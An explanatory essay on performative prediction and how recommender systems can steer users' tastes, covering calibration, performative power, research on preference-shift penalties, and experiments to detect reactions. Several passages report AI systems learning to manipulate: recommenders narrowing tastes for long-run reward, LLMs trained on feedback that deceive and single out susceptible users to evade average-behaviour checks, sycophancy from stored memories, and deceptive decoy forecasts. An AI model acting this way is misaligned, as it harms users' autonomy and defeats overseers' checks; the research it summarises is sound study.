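In the simplest version, the forecaster's only goal is for the average forecast to match the average outcome, and the method is to predict whatever happened last time. If the app uses this method with our contrarian, it first forecasts a 0% chance that she will play an obscure band, so she plays one. It then forecasts 100%, so she doesn't. After a hundred nights, the forecasts and the outcomes both average 50%, even though every forecast was as wrong as possible.

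More refined versions achieve smooth calibration. Perdomo and Recht show that over 10,000 forecasts, the error on any test that changes gradually with the forecast averages at most about 0.014. These versions can also produce ordinary calibration by randomly rounding each forecast to a nearby value on a grid. For instance, a forecast of 0.89 becomes either 0.85 or 0.90. The person may know the unrounded forecast, but she must act before she learns the rounded one. Otherwise, she could defy the rounded forecast just as she defied the original.

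Randomising also helps with stability. Farina and Perdomo show that no matter how people respond, engineers can always find a stable mixture of models, from which they draw one at random for each prediction. This holds even if people see the predictions they receive and react to them. A mixture is stable if no single model would have had a lower average error on the data that the mixture produced.

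One way to build such a mixture is to refit the model repeatedly on all past data, keep every version, and pick among them at random. For a contrarian whose outcomes are always 0 or 1, nearly all the versions predict close to one half. The app's forecasts no longer swing widely, but each forecast is still off by about one half.

Building a mixture can require many releases, and a large platform may release a new model only a few dozen times a year. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) therefore gives a faster method, in which the number of releases grows in proportion to the number of parameters but only with the logarithm of the precision required. This is a great improvement for small models, but a recommender with millions of parameters would still need millions of releases for the guarantee to apply.

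They also show that when εβ/γ is at most 1, engineers can do without randomness by averaging the parameters of the models in a suitable mixture to get a single stable model. This works even at exactly 1, where ordinary retraining can alternate forever. Earlier work by Ioannis Anagnostides and colleagues implies that when εβ/γ is well above 1, finding a single stable model is as hard as a large class of fixed-point problems for which computer scientists doubt that any fast general method exists.

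### A correct and useless 50%

Calibration alone doesn't make a forecast informative. Foster and Hart (2023) compare two forecasters in a place where it rains every other day. One says 100% before each rainy day and 0% before each dry one. The other says 50% every day. Both are perfectly calibrated, but only the first would help someone decide whether to carry an umbrella. Average squared error distinguishes them, since it is 0 for the first forecaster and 0.25 for the second.

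An app could be correct about our listener in the same uninformative way. If she plays obscure bands on half of her evenings, a nightly forecast of 50% is calibrated but doesn't help the app choose tonight's music. Such a forecast may even be easier to keep true than an informative one, because she has less to defy.

When people respond to forecasts, a calibrated forecast can be worse than uninformative. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that a forecaster can always achieve a strong form of calibration, even if people see each forecast before they act. It then gives an example in which doing so produces the largest possible error. In that example, the true chance is one percentage point higher than the forecast when the forecast is 50% or less, and one point lower when it is more than 50%.

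No single announcement is exactly right here. But if the forecaster switches at random between 50% and a figure just above it, her errors cancel out, and her forecasts pass every test that treats nearly equal forecasts alike. The event then happens about half the time, at random, and her average squared error is 0.25. If she announced 0% instead, the event would happen only 1% of the time, and that error would fall to 0.01. Announcing 100% would give the same error.

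Suppose the event is that our listener plays an obscure band tonight. Under the calibrated forecasts, she plays one about half the time, which may be just what she wants. Under the far more accurate forecasts, she would play obscure bands almost every night or almost never, and an app designed only to minimize its error would not favor either outcome.

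## How optimisation comes to steer a taste

An app that cares only about its own error can do better by getting our listener to play obscure bands almost never than by letting her play them half the time. To show where such a gain comes from, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner split a model's error into two parts. Suppose the current model is φ and engineers are thinking of replacing it with θ. The performative risk of θ, written PR(θ), is its average error on the data that its own deployment produces:

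PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))]

The first term is the error θ would make if people kept behaving as they do under φ. Engineers lower it by *learning*, or fitting the model more closely to what people already do. The term in brackets is the change in error caused by people's response to the new model, and lowering it is *steering*.

The formula is true by definition, but it separates a forecast's fit to existing behaviour from the effect of steering, which a single error figure combines. In the earlier example of calibrated forecasts, our listener plays an obscure band on 51% of evenings when the app forecasts 50%. A forecast of 0% fits that behaviour badly, so the first term is 0.51. Once the app announces 0%, she almost stops playing such bands and the error falls to 0.01, so the steering term is −0.50. The 0% forecast fits her old behaviour worse than the 50% forecast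 did, and the whole drop in error comes from steering.

Usually the effect is smaller. In the earlier example of a song promoted to guitar fans, moving from the stable point to the optimum raises the first term from 0.188 to 0.194, and steering then subtracts 0.011. Engineers can look for this pattern by testing a new model on old data before release. If it does worse there but better once it is live, people's tastes may have moved towards the model. The test is rough, because tastes may also have changed for outside reasons and the old data cover only songs that the old model offered.

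### How far a platform can move people

A firm can gain from steering only if people respond to what it does. *Performative power* measures how much they respond. For each change f that the firm could make, let z(u) be the data user u produces now and z_f(u) the data she would produce after the change. Performative power is then

P = the largest value, over all available changes f, of the average expected distance between z(u) and z_f(u)

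Suppose a music app can rearrange its home page so that the share of obscure music people play rises by 20 percentage points for half its users and falls by 20 points for the other half. The overall share stays the same, but the app's performative power is at least 0.2 because the measure counts how far each person moves, regardless of direction.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner report that, under certain conditions, the most a firm can gain by steering is proportional to its performative power, P. A firm with no performative power can only learn users' tastes. In a simple economic model, a monopoly has the most power, and a firm gains power by personalising its predictions. Two firms with interchangeable services have none, because users can switch freely. A listener with ten years of playlists in one app would find it harder to leave.

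Their worked example is web search, where online experiments found that consistently ranking a site lower could reduce its traffic from first position by as much as 66%. They assume that the effect is a fifth smaller in second position, that 80% of a site's search visitors come from Google, and that 70% of those visitors arrive while the site is in the top two. On these figures, Google could influence about 30% of the site's search traffic (0.66 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.7).

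That is a lot of power over clicks, but someone who clicks a different link because it comes first may have the same tastes as before. The calculation also assumes that one person's clicks don't affect another's. This is reasonable for a search page over a few hours, but not for tastes that depend on how widely something has spread. If an app promotes a band to everyone, our listener reacts to what her colleagues listen to as well as to her own home page.

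### Why long-run rewards favour predictable people

Recommenders have traditionally been *myopic*, meaning their training rewards them only for the user's next response. Reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error which actions bring reward, can instead reward them for the total response over many rounds of recommendations.

Suppose an app offers our listener ten songs a week for ten weeks. She plays 60% of a varied playlist, which gives 60 plays. She would play only half of a narrow one at first, but after two weeks her taste would narrow to match it, and she would play 80%. The narrow playlist gives 10 plays in the first two weeks and 64 in the rest, for a total of 74. A myopic system would reject the narrow playlist in the first week, when it gets five plays instead of six. A system that learns from the ten-week total would learn to choose it, even if no engineer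 had thought of narrowing anyone's taste.

Predictable people are useful to such a system because it can offer them the right song more often. But predictability is only a means to more listening, so if erratic listeners played more music, the same training would favour making people erratic. As Carroll, Dragan and colleagues point out in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), some tastes may also yield more reward because there is more content for them, or because strong tastes bring more engagement than mild ones.

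If tastes move easily, a system hardly needs to learn them. Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, model people who come to like a thing more each time they consume it, provided they liked it slightly to begin with. Suppose liking runs from −1 to 1, and each recommendation pulls a person's taste towards the item with a strength of 0.2 times her current liking. Someone who starts at 0.1 reaches about 0.53 after ten recommendations of the same item and 0.97 after twenty. The recommender only has to find one thing she already likes slightly and repeat it. Dean and Morgenstern therefore study the harder task of recommending things people enjoy while leaving their tastes roughly where they were. Their model leaves out boredom, so it would fit our listener badly after the first few weeks.

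### Estimating and penalising the shift

Carroll and colleagues tested whether designers could detect steering before releasing a recommender. They used simulated users because nobody can check an estimate against a real person's true preferences. The simulation represents each user's taste and each item as a direction on a circle. Users all start near 130 degrees and tend to pick items close to their own direction. After each choice, they adjust their taste, weighing what they like now against what they expect the recommender to supply. They choose less randomly around 80 and 270 degrees, so a recommender can score higher by moving them there.

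The researchers estimated tastes using only what a real company could see, namely the lists it offered and the choices people made. They trained a neural network on 7,500 histories of ten choices each. The network predicts a user's next taste, and a fixed formula turns that taste into odds for each item. Training adjusts the network until the odds fit the real choices. To test a new recommender, the researchers let it offer a list, drew a choice from the predicted odds, added both to the history and repeated. The network's estimates were almost as good as estimates calculated using the users' true rules.

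To decide which shifts were unwanted, they chose two paths of taste that they trusted instead of defining bad shifts. Tastes could stay where they started, or move as they would if the recommender offered items at random, which the researchers call natural shifts. They valued each user's choices by her current taste, her starting taste, and the taste she would have had with random recommendations. The penalised recommender tries to maximise the sum of all three values, so it loses reward when it moves people far from the trusted paths.

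| Recommender | Value by current tastes | By starting tastes | By tastes under random recommendations | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-run, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-run, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without the penalty, the long-run recommender earned 31% more engagement than the myopic one and drove users' tastes into one small region. The things users then chose were worth about nothing when judged by their starting tastes. The penalty kept the long-run recommender close to the trusted paths but reduced its engagement by 30%. Carroll and colleagues call this loss slight, but a company that depends on engagement would probably disagree.

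The penalised recommender was bound to do well on the sum because its training rewarded that. More impressively, the method still worked without the true tastes. A penalised recommender trained only on the network's simulated choices scored 15.52. However, the network estimated the steering recommender's score at 8.91, when the true score was 6.33. It ranked the two long-run recommenders correctly but underestimated the harm done by the steering one.

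The researchers acknowledge that they chose a setting that rewards steering, and that real people's tastes probably change in more complicated ways. Their users also never turn against something because the recommender supplied it. For our listener, much would depend on how the app described her starting taste. If it used last year's list of bands, the app would incur the penalty when she dropped those that had since become famous, even though she still liked little-known bands as much as ever.

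### Why short-horizon training is only a partial cure

Designers could reward a recommender only for the user's next response. In the simulation by Carroll and colleagues, this weakened the shift in tastes but did not end it. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike had earlier shown, in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020), that the training procedure can bring back an incentive to change people even if every reward is short-term.

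One experiment used a game in which a learner plays against its own past self. In each round, defecting earns the learner half a point more than cooperating, but cooperating adds one point to its reward in the next round. Always cooperating averages 0 points per round, while always defecting averages −0.5. The designers wanted the learner to ignore the future and defect, because cooperating stands for changing the world now to get easier rewards later. With ordinary short-term training, it did defect.

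Krueger and colleagues then trained many copies at once and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Each copy still learned only from its current reward, but those that happened to cooperate got better results and survived, so cooperation often took over in large groups. Even without this selection, Q-learning, a common method, cooperated 80 to 90% of the time in three of five runs. A learner that mostly repeats its last action is usually cooperating again when the points from its previous cooperation arrive, so it credits them to the current action and overrates cooperating.

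A company could do much the same by accident. If it trains twenty versions of a recommender to get the next click, then keeps the ones with the best figures after a month, it selects for whatever raised those figures, including changes in its listeners.

The researchers also simulated a news service. Showing readers a kind of article made them more interested in it, and readers who disliked the top article used the service less. When the researchers selected learners for accuracy, predictions improved sooner and readers' interests moved faster and further. The makeup of the audience also changed faster, and it usually ended up as a single type of reader. A system can therefore become more accurate because the people it predicts badly have left, without changing the taste of anyone who stays. In the game, rotating the learners among separate copies of the environment removed most of the problem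 because no learner could benefit from its own earlier actions, but this remedy failed in the news simulation.

### Long-run rewards in current systems

By 2026, engineers were training recommenders to increase long-term engagement. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) argues that optimising for immediate engagement can harm long-term value to users. Because retention takes a long time to measure, the method bases the recommender's reward on earlier signals, such as negative reactions and the interests that appear in a user's sequence of actions. In long-running tests on live platforms, it raised engagement and retention. Those gains could mean that people found more of what they liked, or that their tastes became easier to serve.

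A lasting change in what a system recommends does not prove steering either. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes how a recommender that underestimates how much someone likes a kind of content rarely shows them that content, so it gets little evidence of its mistake. A temporary campaign that shows more of the content can reveal that the person likes it, and the feed then stays different after the campaign ends. If our listener's app keeps offering her folk music after a folk promotion ends, the promotion may have revealed a taste she already had.

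AI assistants can also build a profile of someone over months. According to *PersistBench* (2026), ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all keep memories across conversations, typically by giving the model stored facts and preferences at the start of each new one. The paper warns that such profiles could make replies sycophantic, meaning the assistant flatters or agrees with users instead of helping them. An assistant that remembers our listener's love of obscure bands might praise every one she mentions, and she might keep seeing herself as a fan of obscure bands for longer than she otherwise would.

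An assistant can use memory to steer someone, but its incentive to do so depends on what its developers reward. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) trains a reward model on users' judgements of whether and how a reply should draw on their past. This could discourage intrusive or fawning uses of memory. But Krueger and colleagues had already pointed out that whenever training uses human feedback, a system can get better feedback by changing what the humans want.

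Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models to win approval, such as a thumbs-up, from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. When only 2% of users were open to manipulation, the models learned to identify them and treat everyone else properly, so a check on average behaviour could easily miss the problem. This is limited evidence about taste, because the users were simulated and the models were trained to win approval rather than to change tastes. But remembering how people responded before would make it easier for a system to identify those who are susceptible.

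### Steering someone who does the opposite

The app can steer even our contrarian listener, who defies whatever it predicts. Suppose it earns more from famous bands. If it announces that she will spend all her time on obscure bands, she will spend only 30% of her time on them, instead of the 70% she would spend after a forecast of 0%. The announcement is a decoy forecast, which the app shows to produce a response and does not expect to come true. Its private prediction of 30% is correct.

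Forecasts of 0% and 100% would please the user equally, so the app can choose whichever better serves its own objective.

Contrariness alone therefore doesn't protect a person from being steered. To steer her, an app needs her response to depend predictably on its message, and reliable defiance meets that condition as well as obedience does. She adds to the app's performative power because her listening differs by 40 points between the two decoys. An app trained to make accurate announcements has no use for a decoy, but one trained for profit could find a decoy by trial and error, without anyone deciding to deceive her.

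Something close to this happened in Fitzsimons and Lehmann's granola-bar experiment, where the maker of the better bar would have gained from a bad review in the health magazine. But most of the students probably already liked the bar, so the result doesn't show that a decoy can create a taste.

A decoy works only while she thinks the forecast is sincere. If she suspects that it is a ploy to make her defy it, she has to guess how the app predicted she would react, as Holmes and Moriarty did with each other. Constant errors could also ruin the app's reputation for accuracy, which matters because people in the 1975 card experiment defied a forecaster less often when they thought it inaccurate. The app could maintain that reputation by making honest forecasts about things she doesn't care about.

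A person whose response is unpredictable is harder to steer only if the odds stay the same whatever the app announces. If our listener tosses a coin each night to decide what to play, no forecast makes any difference. But if she has a 60% chance of playing an obscure band after one message and a 40% chance after another, the app can influence how often she does so. It can't predict any single evening well, but over 100 evenings it can choose whether she plays obscure bands on about 60 of them or about 40. Someone who always plays obscure bands and never looks at the forecast is perfectly predictable, and no forecast can steer her.

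Tossing a coin also reduces her enjoyment. If she gets 10 units of enjoyment from an obscure band and 8 from a famous one, she loses one unit a night on average compared with always choosing the obscure band. And if the app selects for accuracy, as in the news simulation, it may do better if she leaves than if it keeps serving her.

### Users who push back by ignoring recommendations

Some people try to protect their tastes by skipping part of what an app offers. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025), in *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users*, modelled users who do this deliberately. A taste, x, lies between −1 and +1. For our listener, −1 could mean only obscure bands and +1 only famous ones. Her original taste is x₀, and the app always recommends u. Her taste then changes as follows:

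after a click: new x = αx₀ + βx + (1 − α − β)u

without a click: new x = (αx₀ + βx)/(α + β)

Here α is the weight of her original taste and β the weight of her latest one. In the main numerical example, α = 0.25 and β = 0.2, her taste starts at x₀ = −1, and the app recommends u = +1. If she always clicks, her taste ends up at 0.375, closer to the recommendation than to where it started.

The researchers compared this with two ways of resisting, dividing time into blocks of eight recommendations. Under the *decreasing* policy, she halves her clicks from one block to the next until she stops. Her taste returns to −1, but she gets nothing more from the app. Under the *adaptive decreasing* policy, she makes three fewer clicks than in the previous block only if her taste ended that block at least 0.1 away from the original. With these numbers, she goes from eight clicks to five and then settles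 at two.

The user's utility is λ times her average enjoyment per recommendation, minus (1 − λ) times the distance between her final and original tastes. If every click is worth 1 and the two weights are equal, always clicking gives about −0.19 in the long run, quitting gives 0, and the adaptive policy gives about 0.12. Always clicking is better than quitting only if λ is above about 0.58. The app earned most from users who always clicked and least from those who quit.

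The adaptive policy protects her less than these figures suggest. She checks her taste at the end of each block, after she has ignored six recommendations in a row and it has drifted back to about −0.99. Right after her two clicks, it is about 0.32. Her taste swings widely in every block, but the utility formula leaves this out because it counts only where she ends up.

*Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, 2025) presents a second model, which adds a social network and makes clicking random. The adaptive user lowers her chance of clicking each time her taste drifts past a limit. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh prove that if constant clicking would push her past that limit, her chance of clicking falls to zero in the long run. But her friends keep clicking, and their tastes affect hers. Suppose everyone starts at −1, the app recommends +1, and the weights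 are 0.4 for the original taste and 0.1 for friends' tastes. By their formulas, a user who clicks 90% of the time ends up near 0.02. A user who has stopped clicking ends up near −0.78, because her friends have moved to about 0.11.

Her withdrawal also has little effect on the app. In a simulation with 99 other users who clicked every time, the overall click rate barely changed, so there was little to gain from recommending anything different. Many people would have to push back at once to change what the app offers.

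Both models assume that a taste drifts back to its original position once the clicking stops, so they aren't evidence that real tastes do. They also assume that a user knows her original taste well enough to measure the drift, which is hard to believe of someone whose taste has been moving for years. In the second model, friends always pull a user's taste towards their own. Our listener moves away from her friends' tastes, so if the app spreads her favourite bands among them, she may drop those bands even after deleting the app.

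### Influence and incentive

Any useful service influences taste, so the argument so far may seem to apply too widely. A friend who lends people records changes what they like, and most people would be glad of such a friend. Carroll and colleagues accept that every recommender influences preferences to some degree. Krueger and colleagues give the example of a system that warns drivers of collisions, whose purpose is to make its own predictions false.

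But the reason for a system's influence also matters. Suppose two apps each introduce our listener to Malian guitar music, and she comes to love it. One recommended it because people with her taste usually enjoy it. The other recommended it because listeners who take up the genre skip fewer songs for the rest of the year. She may be equally happy with both apps. But unlike the first, the second would have recommended a genre she enjoyed less if that had led her to skip fewer songs.

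Removing a system's incentive to change people's tastes is different from rewarding the system for keeping those tastes fixed. Krueger and colleagues often prefer removing the incentive, because people also change their preferences in response to good arguments and evidence. An app rewarded for preserving our listener's taste might never have played her the Malian guitarists.

A system can still do harm without any incentive to, as the myopic recommenders show. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) compares eight ways to define what an AI system should aim for when its actions can change what people want. Each may either allow undesirable influence or make the system too cautious to be practical. For example, a music app that avoided every risk of changing a listener's taste could recommend little that she hadn't already heard.

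## How a system could tell a reaction from an ordinary change of taste

Suppose our listener played a recommended band most evenings in March and hasn't played it since May. The app's log shows when she stopped but not the reason, which could be boredom, a passing trend, an overgenerous early rating or a dislike of being catered to. The app should offer her different songs if she is bored, but if she dislikes being catered to, different songs chosen the same way will put her off too.

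### What the log leaves out

Collecting more of the same data doesn't solve the problem, because most recommenders calculate their predictions from a person's history by a fixed rule. Suppose x is the share of a listener's time that goes to obscure bands this month. The app predicts the same share for next month (ŷ = x) and fills her playlist to match. Her actual share next month is 0.9x − 0.3ŷ. Her taste would have faded by a tenth of x anyway, and the app's use of its prediction takes off another three tenths of x.

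The app will log a share of 0.6x, the same share it would log if her taste had faded by 40% with no reaction. The two explanations differ only in how much she would play if the app predicted something else. If it predicted 0, a listener who reacts would play 0.9x and one whose taste had faded would still play 0.6x, but the app never makes that prediction for someone with her history. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) proves that data gathered under a fixed prediction rule can't reveal the effect of predictions without further assumptions.

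Logs also contain changes that have little to do with taste. Chen and colleagues found 1,444 cases in which MovieLens members rated the same film twice, typically about three years apart. The two ratings were identical only 49% of the time, but their correlation was 0.86. Most members had roughly the same opinion of the film as before but gave it a slightly different number of stars.

People are inconsistent about more serious questions too. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2026) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. They analysed 404 participants who completed three to five sessions within about two weeks, with six of the comparisons repeated twice in every session. On average, participants changed their answers to a repeated comparison 6 to 20% of the time, and more often when the comparison was hard. The researchers weren't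 tailoring anything to participants' answers, so these rates are a useful baseline for instability. If listeners changed their minds about 15% of bands in two weeks, that alone would not suggest a reaction to the app. The exact figures may not carry over from moral judgements to music.

Some changes in the kidney study seemed to be more than noise. Many participants came to rely more heavily on the factor they considered most important. Keswani and colleagues point out that these participants may have been getting tired or working out what they really thought. An AI system should probably ignore the change in the first case and follow it in the second, but the choices look the same in both. Models trained on one session also tended to get worse at predicting the later answers of the least consistent participants. An app's predictions would lose accuracy in the same way for a listener who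 was reacting to the app.

Enjoyment can change within half an hour even when no system is adapting to the reader. In *A Field Test of Bandit Algorithms for Recommendations*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2023) had people rate 50 comics, ten from each of five series, on a nine-point scale. One group of 40 people saw the series in rotation, while another group of 38 read all ten comics from one series before starting the next. Both orders were fixed in advance, regardless of what a reader liked. Liberal political cartoons scored 0.57 points higher in rotation, and two other series also scored higher that way. Occasional comic readers rated every series higher in rotation, but daily readers gave higher ratings when each series was shown in a block. These subgroups had only 16 to 23 people each, and the reason for the difference is unclear. An app that assumed everyone gets bored at the same rate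 could easily mistake an occasional reader's boredom for a reaction to being predicted.

### A test with four groups

A randomised experiment can separate a reaction from most of these other causes. Suppose a company chooses 4,000 listeners who already play little-known bands and divides them at random into four equal groups. For the first group, the app predicts what each listener will like but doesn't act on the prediction. The second group gets a playlist of little-known bands without comment. The third gets the playlist and a line stating the prediction. The fourth gets both and is also told that many other people are receiving the same bands. After three months, the company counts how many listeners in each group still play little-known bands.

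| Group | Still listening | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| No catering | 60% | – |
| Silent catering | 50% | −10 points |
| Catering with the prediction shown | 42% | −8 points |
| The same, plus news that others receive it | 30% | −12 points |

The gaps between the groups estimate the effect of adding catering, then announcement, then news of spread. A passing trend or noise in people's earlier ratings should affect all four groups about equally. With 1,000 people in each group, the margin of error on the 8-point gap is about 4 points. With 100 in each, it would be about 14, and the company couldn't tell whether showing the prediction had any effect.

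Of the listeners who got everything, 70% stopped, compared with 40% of the uncatered group, whom the app left alone. Without the uncatered group, an engineer might blame the app for all of the 70%. Of every 100 listeners who got everything, at most 40 of the 70 who stopped would have done so anyway, so the app put off at least 30. It can't have put off more than 60, because only 60 would otherwise have stayed. The experiment can't show which listeners these were.

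The 10-point drop under silent catering still mixes reaction with boredom, because catered listeners hear the bands more often. To separate the two, the company needs a fifth group that hears the same bands as often as the catered listeners do, but by chance, perhaps on a shuffled station that ignores each person's taste. If 54% of that group kept listening, the extra hearings would account for 6 of the 10 points and the tailored playlist for the other 4. The 6 points might not all be boredom, because a shuffled station also plays songs people didn't ask for, which could put off someone who enjoys finding bands herself.

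*The Economics of Recommender Systems* (Aridor, Kluver and colleagues, 2022) reports a real experiment on MovieLens with a similar comparison. The experiment randomly split the 750 films that the site predicted each member would like best into three sets. The site recommended films only from the first set. It asked members how much they expected to like films from the first and second sets, so they saw titles from the second without a recommendation. It did neither with the third. The study followed about 1,000 members for up to about six months, and they watched 1.2% of the films in the third set. Seeing a title added 0.2 percentage points to that figure, while a recommendation added 1.8.

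Exposure alone explains only about a ninth of the effect of a recommendation. These recommendations made people more likely to watch a film, but the study counted new viewings, whereas our listener lost interest only after months of getting what she liked. Aridor and colleagues also randomised films rather than people. If a member had grown tired of recommendations in general and watched fewer films from every set, comparing the sets would not have revealed it.

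### What the test assumes

Spread is the hardest trigger to test because the groups can affect one another. If the app promotes a band to 3,000 listeners, some of the listeners it doesn't cater to will hear about the band from friends. The company could assign whole towns to groups instead of individuals, but that would leave far fewer units to compare. It also has to be truthful when it tells listeners that others receive the bands, so the bands must be spreading while the experiment runs. The 12-point gap therefore measures the effect of being told about the spread, which some listeners in the other groups may have noticed for themselves.

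Each gap also depends on the steps before it. Showing people a prediction might have a larger or smaller effect if the app did not also fill their playlists. To test this, the company would need eight groups, one for every combination of the three triggers. A small average gap could also hide large reactions in opposite directions, since laboratory studies of announced predictions have found people moving both towards a prediction and away from it.

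Counting who is still listening can also mislead. Catered listeners may lose interest in a band but keep playing it because it is on the playlist. The company could turn off catering for everyone in the last few weeks of the test and count the bands people look for on their own. It should count everyone who was there at the start, including those who have since left the app, and exclude newcomers, who can lower a band's average without anyone changing their mind.

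### Using predictions the app has already made

A company may not want to withhold recommendations from a thousand customers. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues propose learning from ordinary operation by recording every prediction and giving it to a second model as an input, together with what the app knew about the person. The second model tries to estimate

M(x, ŷ) = E[Y | X = x, do(Ŷ = ŷ)]

This is the average outcome, Y, for people with history x if the app set its prediction to ŷ, whatever it would normally have predicted. The paper gives three conditions under which recorded data can reveal this average.

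One way to tell them apart is to add a little noise to each prediction. Listeners with the same history then receive different predictions, and any systematic difference in what they play afterward comes from the prediction. But the data cover only predictions that the noise could produce, so small random changes to our listener's score wouldn't directly show what she would do if the app stopped offering her obscure bands altogether.

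The effect can also show up when the app's model is more complex than the relationship it is predicting. In the earlier example, suppose the app had predicted x² instead of x. The listener's share next month would then be 0.9x − 0.3x². If engineers know that this share would depend linearly on x without the prediction, they can attribute the x² term to the prediction and read the size of the reaction, 0.3, from its coefficient. That is a strong assumption, because the relationship would also curve if heavy listeners tired faster, even without any reaction to the app.

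The remaining condition is that predictions fall into separate categories, such as "recommend" and "don't recommend". A listener just above the cut-off gets the playlist and one just below it doesn't, although their tastes are nearly the same. A jump in later listening at the cut-off is therefore the effect of the playlist. Applying the result to everybody requires assuming that the playlist affects a devoted fan in the same way as someone who barely qualified.

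The researchers tested these conditions on census income data with simulated effects of prediction added. When a fixed linear rule made the predictions, including them as an input made the second model worse at predicting outcomes under a new rule. When any one of the conditions held, including the predictions reduced the model's error to about that of a model trained on data from the new rule. The theory assumes that a prediction about one person doesn't affect anyone else, so it could help to measure reactions to catering or announcement, but not reactions to spread.

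### Clicks as instructions

The experiment and the recorded predictions both treat behaviour as evidence of taste, but people also use their behaviour to tell an app what to do. For *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024), Cen, Ilyas and colleagues built a music player, recruited 750 people to use it, and analysed data from 657 of them. Each person had two five-minute sessions with random songs. Before the second session, the researchers told some participants that the software would give more weight to their likes and dislikes, and others that it would give more weight to how long they listened to each song. The rest got no such information.

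Participants who had heard about likes and dislikes used those buttons for 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 for those who had heard about listening time. The songs came from the same random pool, so a difference in taste is unlikely to explain the gap. Separately, the researchers had told half of all participants at the start to expect personal recommendations at the end. These participants liked or disliked 3.6 more songs than the others and skipped three more songs within the first five seconds.

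Some participants may have taken the mention of likes as a request to use the button. That doesn't easily explain why people told about listening time used the button less than those told nothing, or why the promise of recommendations also changed behaviour. In a survey afterwards, about 47% described doing something similar on real platforms. That figure is rough because ChatGPT sorted the answers and its results varied widely between runs. One participant held back because "what I like today might not be what I will like tomorrow." Others gave a thumbs-up to songs they disliked to get more from the same genre.

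In the four-group test, some of the 8-point drop after the app shows its prediction could come from listeners skipping bands they still like. Seeing the prediction reminds our listener that the app tracks what she plays, so she may skip a band to avoid getting a month of similar ones. Turning off catering for the last few weeks helps only if she believes that what she plays during those weeks won't affect her future playlists.

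### Asking the listener

The simplest alternative is to ask people what they like. In the study by Chen and colleagues, MovieLens members predicted their own ratings much better than the site did. The site's recommender was weak, so the researchers trained stronger ones on about 33 million ratings. The correlation between predicted and actual ratings was 0.54 to 0.59 for these recommenders, still below the members' 0.69. Adding a member's own forecast to all the information available to the software reduced its average squared error by 26%.

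The members' advantage was greatest where the software had little data, especially for films that few people had rated, which is encouraging for a listener who loves obscure bands. The trained recommenders did about as well as members at ranking one person's films, and at least as well on old, heavily rated films.

However, members ignored 98.8% of about three million prompts asking such questions, and the main comparison includes only 277 people. Making a forecast might also influence the rating that follows it. To check this, the researchers looked at 238 films that members said they hadn't seen but had rated earlier, typically about four years before. Members' forecasts for these films had a correlation of 0.67 with their old ratings, which the forecasts can't have affected.

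These members were forecasting how much they would like a film, which is easier than explaining why they had stopped liking something. Chen and colleagues cite Kahneman and Snell's finding that people mispredict how repeated exposure will change their liking. Our listener's answers would be more useful as another outcome to measure in the experiment. If listeners whom the system caters to play fewer obscure bands, but expect to enjoy an unfamiliar one as much as the other listeners do, catering has probably changed their behaviour more than their taste.

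But asking about a taste can also change it. In the film experiment, the 0.2-point rise from exposure came from asking people about films they hadn't seen. If an app asks our listener every week whether she still likes little-known bands, she can guess its prediction about her, so an app that was catering to her silently has in effect announced that prediction. The company could ask only a random half of each group and check whether that half then listens differently.

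People may also react to knowing that a system is learning from them. In *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024), people played a game in which they could accept or reject another player's division of a few dollars. Those who believed they were training an AI rejected unfair offers more often, even when this cost them money. WashU, the researchers' university, reports that they kept doing so after learning that their choices no longer trained the AI. The game concerned fairness, not taste, but if listeners react similarly, they may not return to their old habits during a period without measurement.

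Lasting effects also make it hard to test a single person. The app could cater to our listener on some evenings, chosen at random, and leave her alone on others. Suppose she would play obscure bands on 60% of evenings without catering and 50% with it. Even if no evening affected the next, the app would need about 190 evenings of each kind before the 10-point gap exceeded its margin of error. That would take just over a year, during which her taste could change for other reasons. And if catering puts her off gradually, the effect will carry over into the evenings when the app leaves her alone, so the measured gap will understate it.

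## What it would mean to serve such a taste

Even if a music app ran every test it needed and learned exactly why our listener had stopped playing a band, it would still have to decide what to offer her next. She loved the band in March and avoids it now, and if the app had left her alone she might love it still. Each of these facts suggests a different answer about what she likes, and the app can't determine which is right by collecting more data about her behaviour.

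Designers of recommenders usually justify them by saying that people are better off when they get what they prefer. Khosrowi and Beck (2026), in *Like It or Not*, call this justification defective because research on recommenders has no coherent account of how preference, choice and welfare relate. The three can easily differ for our listener. On a tired evening she chooses whatever the playlist starts with, although she prefers little-known bands. An hour in a record shop might do her the most good, even if she spent much of it on music she dislikes.

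*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* formalizes the problem by describing a person at time t with a state, θ_t, which covers her preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each state has its own reward function, R_θ, which scores whatever the system does, and the system's actions can move her from one state to another. If one course of action scores highest on every reward function she could come to have, the system should follow it. Otherwise, the designers have to decide which reward functions count, and the paper compares eight ways to do so.

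| Standard | Whose judgment counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person as she is at each moment | Rewards making her easier to please |
| Final reward | The person as she ends up | Ignores her earlier objections |
| Initial reward | The person as she started | Can lock her into old tastes |
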